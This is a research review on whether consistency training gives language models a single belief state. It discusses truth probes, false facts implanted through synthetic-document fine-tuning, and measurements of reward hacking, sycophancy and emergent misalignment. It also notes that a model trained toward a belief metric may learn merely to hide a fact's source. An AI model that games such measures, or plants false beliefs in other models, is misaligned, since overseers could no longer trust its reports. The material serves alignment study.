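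When Africa and Mani measured $\eta$, however, it was mostly flat. High-scoring and low-scoring responses were about equally likely to be flawed, so choosing between them should have had little effect. Generating only one response also reduced reward hacking about as well as choosing among several, or better. When the model scored its own responses, using one candidate lowered the reward hacking rate by 22 percentage points, while using eight did not lower it.

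The researchers therefore tested training with no selection. They generated a response to each prompt by choosing the flawed model's most probable token at each step, then fine-tuned the model on these responses. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, although the average reductions were only 7.1 and 0.8 points. Much of the improvement that seemed to come from enforcing consistency may come from fine-tuning a model on its own responses. Africa and Mani attribute the improvement to a difference between the new training responses as a whole and the flawed model's usual responses, but they do not fully explain the cause.

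Self-training did not explain the rise in sycophancy. It lowered the average rate by 0.7 points, whereas four of the five methods that choose or alter responses raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. This suggests that choosing or altering responses contributes to the rise, but only one of the direct comparisons with self-training was statistically significant. The condition above doesn't explain the rise either, because the curves are flat.

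Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome of training depends on how stable the flaw is. Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, is a simple habit that works the same way everywhere, whereas reward hacking takes a different form in each task. As evidence, they gave the same prompts to a small and a large Llama model and found that the responses diverged about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it measures differences between two models, not how one model's behaviour varies.

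Results from larger models fit the idea better. In all ten runs on models with 70 billion parameters, the methods made reward hacking more common, by an average of 23 points. The researchers suggest that larger models may exploit tasks more coherently, which would make the flaw stable enough for consistency training to reinforce. However, they ran each combination of model and method only once.

The rise in sycophancy also depended on earlier training. It averaged 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but there was almost no change in the version its developers had already trained as an assistant. Africa and Mani offer a related explanation for why BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in the experiments by Irpan and colleagues but increased it in theirs. They argue that ordinary models rarely flatter the user when answering a plain prompt, whereas their flawed models often did. Their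 own example fits this explanation poorly, because its plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and includes no answer from the user for the model to flatter.

### Invariance and belief

If a model's answer to a question changes with the user's opinion, it has no unified belief on that question, even if its activations still encode the right answer. To have a unified belief, a model must therefore give the same answer regardless of irrelevant remarks.

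Giving the same answer with and without a misleading cue is not enough to show that the answer is correct, because a model can repeat the same error in both cases, just as it can repeat an error often enough to win a majority vote. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia whether or not a user suggests Melbourne, BCT treats "Sydney" as the correct target, and there is no gap for Rate Matching to close. A model that had learned to ignore all such suggestions would also keep answering "Sydney" when a user correctly suggested Canberra.

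Another person's opinion is sometimes evidence. For example, a geographer's remark about a capital deserves more weight than a guess. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their training could teach a model to ignore too much. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) finds that the training makes a model follow cues less often but doesn't teach it which cues to follow.

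A model that flatters everyone can also pass a test of whether it ignores misleading cues. If it praises every business plan, whether or not the user claims to have written it, it is invariant to the cue, but its praise reflects no judgement of the plan. Adding or removing remarks about the author would not reveal this. An examiner would have to change the plan itself, for instance by making its costs exceed its income, and see whether the praise stops.

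## What would show one belief state rather than agreement on tested questions?

Training can make a model's answers agree, but whether those answers amount to a belief depends on what a belief is. Philosophers have three main views on this, and a consistency method can produce a belief according to one view but not another.

### Three views of belief

On the dispositional view, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel as people who believe it typically do. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) uses the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this tends to say so when asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of these dispositions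 she has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that she believes there is beer in the fridge.

Some of these dispositions involve conscious experience, which language models may lack. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, therefore defines a substitute without it, which he writes as "belief*". A language model has a belief* in a statement if, roughly:

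- it consistently affirms the statement when asked directly;
- it often affirms it when the statement bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies the statement, claims ignorance of it or denies what plainly follows from it;
- it commonly draws the conclusions that follow from this and its other beliefs*, when they matter to its answer;
- these tendencies stay fairly stable unless it receives evidence against the statement.

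In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then counted along the row and concluded that it was cobalt. Schwitzgebel judged that models of that time did not generally meet the conditions, but probably met them for common knowledge such as the capital of France.

On the interpretive view in Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), we predict what a person will do by treating her as a rational agent, working out what she ought to believe and want in her situation, and expecting her to act accordingly. Any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. The strategy begins by assuming that the system accepts every implication of its beliefs and no contradictions, then relaxes this assumption where the system falls short.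 *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that, for the philosopher Donald Davidson, nobody can attribute beliefs correctly without applying norms of coherence and rationality. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, read him as holding that isolated "beliefs" that fail to cohere would not be beliefs at all.

On the representational view, a person believes something when an internal representation with the right content plays the right causal role in her thinking. Schwitzgebel gives this definition in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, where he objects that the view assumes too much about how minds are built. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a theory of this kind in *Against dispositionalism*. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore (2023) says that a dispositional account identifies a belief with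 a surface pattern, while a representational account identifies it with whatever causes that pattern.

Suppose consistency fine-tuning has corrected the swallow model. On the dispositional view, the method has succeeded if the model now treats the swallow as a bird across a wide range of questions, inferences and tasks. On the interpretive view, it has succeeded if we can predict the model's behaviour by assuming that it believes this. Neither view makes belief depend on inner workings, so broad enough agreement may be all that belief requires. Schwitzgebel writes that, on such views, a lump of balsa wood would have a certain belief if it could always behave exactly like a person who has it. On the representational view, the method has succeeded only if one internal state causes the answers. The corrected model might still lack the belief, because a long list of separately learned answers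 could produce the same behaviour.

In practice the views differ less than this suggests. Schwitzgebel stresses that nobody can list all the dispositions that make up a belief, because we can always think of new ones. A developer can enforce only a finite list, so whichever view the developer prefers, the useful evidence comes from questions the list doesn't cover.

### The same rules allow many sets of answers

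The five statements in the swallow example were that a swallow is a bird, has wings, lays eggs, is a fish and has gills. There are $2^5 = 32$ ways to label them true or false. Of these, 13 satisfy the five rules (a bird has wings, lays eggs, is not a fish and has no gills, and a fish has gills), but only one of the 13 is correct. If "bird" is true, the rules determine the other four labels, which gives one labelling. If "bird" is false, "wings" and "eggs" can each be true or false, and "fish" and "gills" can take any of the three combinations that satisfy the last rule, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$.

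Two models might answer all five questions correctly for different reasons. One might have a single commitment to the swallow being a bird, while the other has learned five separate replies. Asking the same questions again cannot distinguish them, and training the second model on a sixth question only adds another separate reply. This is a case of underdetermination, in which the same evidence fits more than one hypothesis.

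New questions can separate the hypotheses. Suppose the model with the single commitment answers each new question about swallows correctly 95% of the time, and the model with separate replies does so 60% of the time. If the second model's errors are independent, ten correct answers in a row are

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.60}\right)^{10} \approx 99$$

times as likely to come from the first model. If the ten questions were in the training data, both models would probably answer them correctly, and the ratio would be close to 1.

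### Looking for a consistent direction inside the model

The same problem arises when researchers look for beliefs in a model's activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find them using consistency alone. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each. It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that an internal probe cannot simply detect the final word. It then trains the probe, without any correct answers, to give the two texts probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, that minimise

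$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that do not sum to 1. Giving every text a probability of 0.5 would satisfy that term, but the second term penalises it. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues expected few features of a model other than truth to satisfy this constraint. Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after adjusting for a bias towards one option. When the researchers put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. This suggested that the probe had found something more stable than the model's output.

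Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy the constraint by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, not only truth. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has an even number of words and 0 if not, and suppose a probe outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The first term of the loss is then $[h - h]^2 = 0$, and the second is $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2 = 0$. The total loss is zero, although the probe's output depends only on whether the word count is even.

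The proof shows that such probes are possible but doesn't show that training would find them, so the researchers also ran experiments. They gave a model with 70 billion parameters film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes instead identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. In a third, the probes had to classify the topic of a text, and the examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted her wrong answer whenever the text was about a company.

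Adding implication and mutual exclusion to the loss might exclude bananas and word counts, but it would not exclude Alice's opinions, because a model that predicts text by many kinds of people benefits from representing what those people believe, and their beliefs are roughly consistent too. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes in the second experiment may have detected only whether the label matched the word in Alice's opinion, rather than the opinion itself. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix for the same difficulty, that the most prominent feature left after removing the yes/no difference may not be knowledge.

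### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

Consistency is one of four requirements that Herrmann and Levinstein set for an internal representation to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Requirement | What the representation must do | Does enforcing consistent answers ensure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mark mostly true statements as true, on topics where the model should know the answer | No, since most labellings that satisfy the swallow rules are wrong |
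| Coherence | Obey logic or probability, survive rewording and extend to combinations such as "A and B" | Only in part, for the answers and relations enforced |
| Uniformity | Represent truth in the same way across subjects | No, since matching answers can have different internal causes |
| Use | Help determine what the model writes | No, since a stored answer to one question may affect nothing else |

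Accuracy is one of the requirements because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. It applies to the representation as a whole, so a model can still have a false belief about, say, the capital of Australia. Accuracy alone is not enough. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained on non-negated true and false statements. When they added negated statements to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned something that matched truth only in the original data.

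The requirement that a model represent truth in the same way across subjects is partly practical. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would grant that it had beliefs in some sense, but not that it had a single belief-like representation. Training on answers does little to ensure a single representation. For example, bias-augmented consistency training made one model's responses more alike but moved its activations further apart.

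More capable ordinary models seem to be more uniform. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all of them in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier failures to the models rather than the probes. However, they set a low bar for success, counting any result better than chance.

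As a test of whether a model uses a representation, Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. A researcher alters the activation that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Such tests are hard to design in general, because a belief affects behaviour only in combination with goals. A model with the goal of informing a user and one with the goal of deceiving them would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things.

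### What shared errors reveal

Agreement between answers is evidence of a common source only if it exceeds what accuracy alone would produce. Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions about each of many topics. The two questions on a topic have the same correct answer, and the model gets each right 90% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Agreement of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 87.5% |
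| Only the first wrong | 9% | 2.5% |
| Only the second wrong | 9% | 2.5% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 7.5% |
| **Agreement** | **82%** | **95%** |

With independent errors, the answers agree 82% of the time although nothing connects them. If they agree 95% of the time, they differ on 5% of topics, split evenly between the two questions because both have the same error rate. The model gets each question wrong on 10% of topics, so it must get both wrong on 7.5%. In general, with error rate $e$ and disagreement rate $d$,

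$$\text{share of errors in common} = \frac{e - d/2}{e} = 1 - \frac{d}{2e}$$

This gives 75% in the second case and 10% under independence. Farquhar and colleagues similarly compared contrast-consistent search with a method that ignores consistency. In every case, the two agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. The researchers took this as a sign that the consistency term contributed little.

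An excess of shared errors suggests that something links the two questions, but the link may be the difficulty of the topic rather than a belief. Suppose the model answers both questions correctly on 80% of topics and, on the rest, picks between two answers at random for each question. It is right 90% of the time on each question, but when it gets one wrong, it also gets the other wrong half the time. If the difficult questions are also misleading, so that the model answers each one wrongly three times in four, that share rises to 75%.

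A habit of answering "yes" would have a similar effect, because it produces errors on both questions whenever the correct answer to both is "no". The tester can check for this by rewording one question so that the correct answers are opposites. Open questions provide better evidence, because separate guesses at a name or place rarely fit together. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in one conversation and places the parliament there in another, the difficulty of the questions alone does not explain why the errors match. However, the model might have learned both claims from the same mistaken text, or might be imitating someone who believes them.

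Consistency fine-tuning can also create shared errors, because it rewards wrong answers that match. If training raises agreement from 82% to 95% while accuracy stays at 90%, the extra agreement on the trained pairs shows only that the training worked. Extra agreement can be evidence of a common source only on pairs that training did not cover.

### Tests that separate the two hypotheses

A single commitment and a list of matched answers lead to different predictions wherever the list runs out.

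| Test | One commitment | Separately matched answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a type of relation absent from training | The answers fit together | The answers fit no better than before training |
| Set a task that depends on the fact | The model acts in line with its answer | The action may contradict the answer |
| Challenge the answer | Pressure leaves it unchanged; good evidence changes it and related answers | The trained answer may hold while related ones give way |
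| Change one fact | Answers that depend on it change, and others stay the same | Only the answers included in the change are updated |
| Alter an internal component | Related answers change together | Each answer can change separately |

The first test needs a new relation as well as new facts, because training on paraphrases can carry over to new subjects. Invented facts are useful because the model cannot have learned their consequences one by one from its original training data.

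Schwitzgebel uses the example of a nursing robot to illustrate how a belief should show in action. The robot has left a patient's pills in a drawer, and somebody secretly moves them. If the robot believes* that the pills are still there, it should go to that drawer at pill time, tell others that the pills are in it, and search or call for help when it finds the drawer empty. The tester needs to know the robot's goal to interpret what it does. Schwitzgebel makes the same point about people. A man who is stingy with his beer may deny having any, and his denial does not count against his believing that it is in the fridge.

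A similar explanation could apply to VAL-Bench, where Gupta and colleagues gave the chat version of GPT-5 only 19 out of 100 for keeping the same stance on opposing prompts. The model may have no stance on these issues, or it may have argued both sides because the user asked it to, as a debater would.

Testers should challenge a model's answer both with and without evidence. Keeping the answer when a user merely insists on another is a good sign, but a model trained to ignore remarks would also keep it. Testers therefore also need to present real evidence, which a model with a belief should respond to. Related questions are useful in both cases. If a model still answers that a swallow is a bird after a challenge but now says it has gills, its answers probably don't come from one belief state.

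Pres and colleagues express the test of a changed fact as an equation:

$$f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$$

Here $g$ changes a fact and $g'$ makes the matching change to the model's answers. In their example, a model that has learned that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in the country's feudal period. The tester should choose consequences that training did not state, which is hard when a method such as Deductive Closure Training has the model write many of them for its own training. The tester should also check that unrelated answers stay the same, since a model that changed every answer would also change the right ones.

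The internal test must distinguish a general marker of truth from the state behind a particular belief. If altering one direction makes the model call every true statement false, that reveals how the model labels statements, but it does not show that its answers about swallows have a common source. Better evidence would be a component that, when altered, changes the answers about a swallow's wings, gills and housing together but leaves the answers about salmon alone. An equally large change in a random direction should not have the same effect.

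A model playing a character could pass most of these tests within one conversation. If a user asks it to speak as someone who thinks the Earth is flat, the role can determine its inferences, its travel plans and its replies to objections. These answers all come from the role, so they should change when the role ends. The tester therefore has to repeat the tests in separate conversations that do not mention the role.

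### Human beliefs are fragmented too

One objection is that people would fail such tests too. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes someone who sincerely affirms that all races are intellectually equal but often acts as if they were not. Schwitzgebel's earlier paper describes a mother, Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana. Yet she grows suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he does smoke it. If people like this have beliefs, the objection goes, it is unfair to require more of a language model.

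This is a good argument against requiring perfection. Herrmann and Levinstein ask only that a model's representation be coherent enough to be worth calling a belief, which is also how they describe human beliefs. But the human examples do not show that agreement on a few questions is sufficient. Schwitzgebel concludes that Geraldine neither fully believes nor fully fails to believe that her son smokes. The same conclusion could apply to a model that gives the right answer when asked but plans as though that answer were false.

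Talk of belief is also useful only if fragmented beliefs are the exception. Schwitzgebel writes that if most people were like Geraldine, the typical patterns we associate with beliefs would have little purpose. Human lapses often take a recognisable form, such as denying something out of a motive to deny it, or recognising a fact but being unable to recall it. Some inconsistencies in language models are recognisable too, such as answers that change to match the user's opinion. Others, such as an answer that changes after an irrelevant sentence about musicians, are harder to anticipate.

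The larger difference is in how much we can infer from a few good answers. People who show some of the dispositions that go with a belief usually show the rest, so if someone explains that a swallow is a bird, we can expect her not to put it in an aquarium. This inference is weaker when someone has prepared for the test. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has memorised for an exam that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but does not know whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. She will get the date right, but she will not conclude that Europeans landed there. Similarly, a model's answers to related questions it was fine-tuned on are weak evidence of how it will answer others.

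## What do tests beyond the enforced questions find?

In the game of twenty questions, a player secretly picks something and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the player has really picked something, every answer depends on that choice, and the player should name the same thing whenever asked to reveal it. The game can therefore test whether a model's answers have a common source.

### A secret pick that keeps changing

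Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had language models play two versions of the game. In one, the model had to secretly choose one of ten listed numbers between 0 and 99. In the other, it chose from ten named things. A second model asked the questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had selected, so the reply could not influence later answers in the main game.

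Suppose the list includes 47 and 83, and the model answers the side question with 47. In the main game, it then says its number is above 50. When the researchers repeat the side question, it answers 83. The guesser sees no inconsistency because 83 fits every answer in the main game.

GPT-4o changed its pick on 43% of turns in the number game and 23% in the other version. It did so at least once in every game, yet its visible answers never contradicted each other. Written reasoning lowered from 81% to 29% the share of number games in which DeepSeek-V3.1's visible answers contradicted each other, but raised from 38% to 54% the share of turns on which its pick changed.

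The paper's formula for its contradiction measure describes games without a contradiction, but the tables mark lower values as better, and the discussion treats the drop in DeepSeek's score as an improvement. The figures therefore make sense only as the share of games with a contradiction. If they were the share without one, GPT-4o would have contradicted itself in every game.

Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B on 1,009 examples from number games without visible contradictions. The loss had two parts:

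$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left[\alpha\, D(P_t \,\|\, P_{\text{first}}) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reply}}\right]$$

Here $P_t$ is the distribution of the model's probabilities over the ten numbers when it answers the side question at turn $t$, and $P_{\text{first}}$ is the distribution the first time it answers. The KL divergence $D$ penalises the model for changing its pick. The other part is ordinary training on replies to the side question. Neither part trains the model directly on its yes-or-no answers.

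| Training | Turns on which the pick changed | Games with a changed pick | Games with a visible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Replies to the side question | 32% | 76% | 14% |
| Stable probabilities | 14% | 95% | 100% |
| Both | 14% | 95% | 95% |

Training for stable probabilities made the pick change less often, but the model still contradicted itself in every game. If the pick had determined the yes-or-no answers, a steadier pick should have made them more consistent. A model could satisfy the stability part of the loss by naming the same position in the list every time, whatever it answered in the main game. Training on replies removed most of the contradictions, but the pick still changed on almost a third of turns.

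The experiment was small. The percentages of games are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests about 21 games per model, and many games shared their opening turns. Training and testing also used the same game.

Perhaps the models never picked a number. A person who picks a number can remember it, but the conversation contains no record of a model's secret choice. The activations from earlier tokens could hold such a record, but the study does not look for one there. Luo and colleagues report that the choice stays stable when the conversation states it. A changed pick may therefore mean that the model makes up a new number each time to fit the answers so far, rather than abandoning an earlier choice.

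Either way, the visible answers do not come from a single lasting choice. But this is weak evidence of how a model holds a belief about the capital of France, because training can store that fact in the weights, while the secret number is new in each game. Stored beliefs are easier to test when researchers know how the model acquired them.

### Facts implanted through documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught models false facts and measured how deeply the models believed them. They compared three methods, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B:

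- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** A language model writes 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true. The researchers fine-tune the model on these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
- **Prompting.** The model's instructions present the fact as true. The researchers used the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts.
- **Direct editing.** A program calculates a change to particular weights that links a subject to a new answer, for example linking the best temperature for baking a cake to 450°F instead of 350°F.

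The 24 facts ranged from plausible events to obvious falsehoods. One was that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, after the model's training data ended. Another was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square.

The researchers tested whether a model used a fact by setting tasks that did not mention it. A model taught the wrong baking temperature had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate depends on the fact only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Prompting and document training both affected such answers, except on some of the obvious falsehoods. Direct editing often changed one aspect of the fact but not its consequences.

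Prompting did much worse than document training when the models were challenged. The researchers told each model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of it. Longer reasoning made little difference. When the researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, the model changed its position within a reasoning trace in at most 10% of cases.

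Internal probes gave a more mixed result. A standard truth probe usually classified facts implanted by prompting or document training as true, and the facts they replaced as false. The researchers then ran a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, training probes on many topics to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes still identified most implanted facts as false on topics they had not been trained on. But among facts implanted by document training, they missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

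Even a successful probe does not prove disbelief. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have detected a trace of that style instead.

Belief in the most implausible false facts remained brittle. After document training, a model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, the model could identify it as false. These facts also needed more varied training documents. For one fact, the model's open-ended answers agreed with the false claim 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% after equally long training on 2,000 documents repeated many times.

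Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 but varied how different they were. At one extreme, all the texts paraphrased a single description. These worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on practical tasks, implications and estimates. Consistency training that teaches a model to answer many wordings of a question alike could similarly make its direct answers stable without much changing how it acts on the fact. This is only an analogy, because training on the paraphrases taught a new fact and did not reward agreement between existing answers.

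The results probably overstate how far models can infer consequences by themselves. Each set of training documents was based on a description that included some implications of the false facts, so the documents may have stated consequences similar to the test answers. However, the model learned more than English phrases, since after training on English documents alone, it supported the false facts about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

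### Facts that hold only while they are in the prompt

Document training requires a new training run for each set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. Each training example put a fact there, followed by a document that treated it as true. The researchers then tested the model with facts it had not seen in training.

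A response counted as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without naming the prompt as the source in either the answer or the written reasoning. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The 9% figure is low partly because the original model, when it went along with a false fact, almost always mentioned that the prompt had supplied it.

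The new model resisted challenges less well than models trained separately on documents about each fact. In one test, the user asked whether the fact was accurate, told the model to reconsider, and then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The new model kept affirming the fact more often than the original model, but less often than the separately trained ones. It also did worse on questions that assumed the truth. For example, a model told that New York City is in the Himalayas might be asked to recommend ferries for seeing the skyline of a city on the Atlantic.

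Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into words they make more likely to appear in the output. When the original model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "incorrect" were prominent. In the trained model, these words were no more prominent for false facts in the prompt than for true ones. This suggests that the trained model was not internally representing the fact as false while responding as if it were true, although the lens could miss a representation that does not correspond to those words.

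In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. This raised the belief rate, but they warn that the result is harder to trust because the training targeted their measure of belief. The model may have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt, which is also a problem with cue-invariance training.

The model treated the fact as true only when the prompt included it, and the researchers chose their training settings to achieve this. A fact can therefore guide the model's answers, inferences and tasks in one conversation but not its answers in the next. Such a belief is more like an entry in BeliefBank's record than a belief stored in the model's weights.

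### Reordering and combining the same evidence

A belief should also respond to evidence in an orderly way. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues had models read summaries of biology experiments and state the probability that a related hypothesis was true. A typical hypothesis is that a drug makes a gene more active in a certain line of cancer cells.

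They measured the weight of each piece of evidence by how much it changed the odds:

$$w = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}}$$

Weight of evidence is measured in decibans (dB). A result that raises a probability from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4, a weight of about 6 dB.

The researchers tested the effect of order by placing one strongly supporting result at four different positions among nine neutral ones. The stated probability should be the same each time.

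To test combination, they took a supporting result and made an opposite version of it, for example by changing an increase in gene activity into an equal decrease. They showed the model each result alone and then both together, and calculated

$$\text{combination error} = \left|\,w_{\text{both}} - (w_{\text{support}} + w_{\text{oppose}})\,\right|$$

Suppose the supporting result moves a model's probability from 50% to 80% and the opposing result moves it from 50% to 20%. The weights are +6 and −6 dB, so the two results together should leave it at 50%. If the model's probability is 70% instead, the error is about 3.7 dB.

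The researchers compared existing models with Ibis0, three versions of Qwen3 that they had trained on the outcomes of real experiments. Two versions state a probability in words, and their reward is $1 - (p - \theta)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $\theta$ is 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if not. The third outputs a single number instead of text. None was rewarded for ignoring order or for combining evidence consistently.

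| Model | Effect of putting the strong result first | Combination error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, immediate answer | +0.69 dB | 7.54 dB |
| Qwen3, written reasoning | +0.20 dB | 2.87 dB |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | +0.18 dB | 0.94 dB |
| Ibis0, written reasoning | −0.27 dB | 0.98 dB |
| Ibis0, single number | +1.01 dB | 4.16 dB |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 dB | 0.26 dB |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 dB | 1.55 dB |

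An error of 7.54 dB would turn a 50% probability into 85%, while an error of 0.94 dB would turn it into 55%. The order effects were smaller, and the largest, 1.01 dB, would move a 50% probability only to about 56%.

Training for accurate probabilities thus greatly reduced an inconsistency it did not target in the two versions that answer in words. This is some evidence that consistency can emerge from broad training on outcomes. But accurate forecasts were not always consistent, since the version that outputs a single number made the most accurate forecasts of all the models and also had the largest order effect.

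Consistent combination did not guarantee accurate forecasts either. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest combination error, but its forecasts scored no better overall than a constant forecast of 50%. It ranked likely hypotheses above unlikely ones reasonably well, but its probabilities were too low and changed too much in response to new evidence.

The combination test assumes that the results are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true, since only then should their weights of evidence add up. But the opposing result is an altered copy of the supporting one, so a careful reader might take the conflict as a sign that the measurements are unreliable. A model could therefore have a good reason to depart from the sum, although this is unlikely to explain an error as large as 7.54 dB.

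### Do models believe what they say in character?

A model that plays a historical figure can produce a large set of related claims without believing them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026), using ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five typical characters from past periods. For each character, they collected false statements that the character would have believed. One of Darwin's was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. For comparison, they used statements on the same topics that were also false but that the character would have rejected.

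The researchers scored the statements with truth probes, on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also inserted each false claim into the model's earlier turn and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

When a prompt described a character, Llama 3.3 70B identified as that character every time, but its probe scores barely changed. The researchers also changed the model's weights in three ways. The first was fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. The second was a longer character training that taught the model to prefer responses fitting a written outlook and to describe itself as the character. The third, included for comparison, was training on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment.

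| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not fully comparable with the others because it uses different claims. Its probe score covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while the other two columns cover a wider set.

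After fine-tuning on 300 answers, the model had learned to sound like Darwin, but it defended only 14% of the false statements he would have accepted, compared with 65% of the true ones. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as Darwin, so the low rate does not simply mean that it had dropped the role.

Slocum and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on conversations in which its instructions said that a claim was false but told it to pretend the claim was true. When they removed the instructions, the model no longer answered as if the claim were true. Labelling training documents as false did much less to prevent belief, and models still came to believe the more plausible claims. What a model learns from false statements therefore depends partly on whether the training presents them as part of a role.

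### Why a truth probe is not a belief detector

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may measure how plausible or coherent a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. Their figures suggest that plausibility does affect the scores. After fine-tuning on 300 answers, the false claims that characters would have believed scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. These claims therefore scored about 0.38 in the original model, well above the average for ordinary falsehoods, before anyone had trained it to play a character.

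Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents truth. After emergent misalignment, the direction that separated true from false statements had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original direction, so the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. However, the new probes may measure a somewhat different property from the original.

The score for the longer character training is particularly uncertain. The paper describes 0.124 in one place as the rise in the score for false claims, and in another as how much more that score rose than the score for the comparison statements. It attributes the latter measurement to layer 30, near which the original model's probe could not distinguish true from false statements in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe worked, the score for false claims rose by 0.201 more than the score for the comparison statements, which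 supports the claim that this training changed more than the model's wording.

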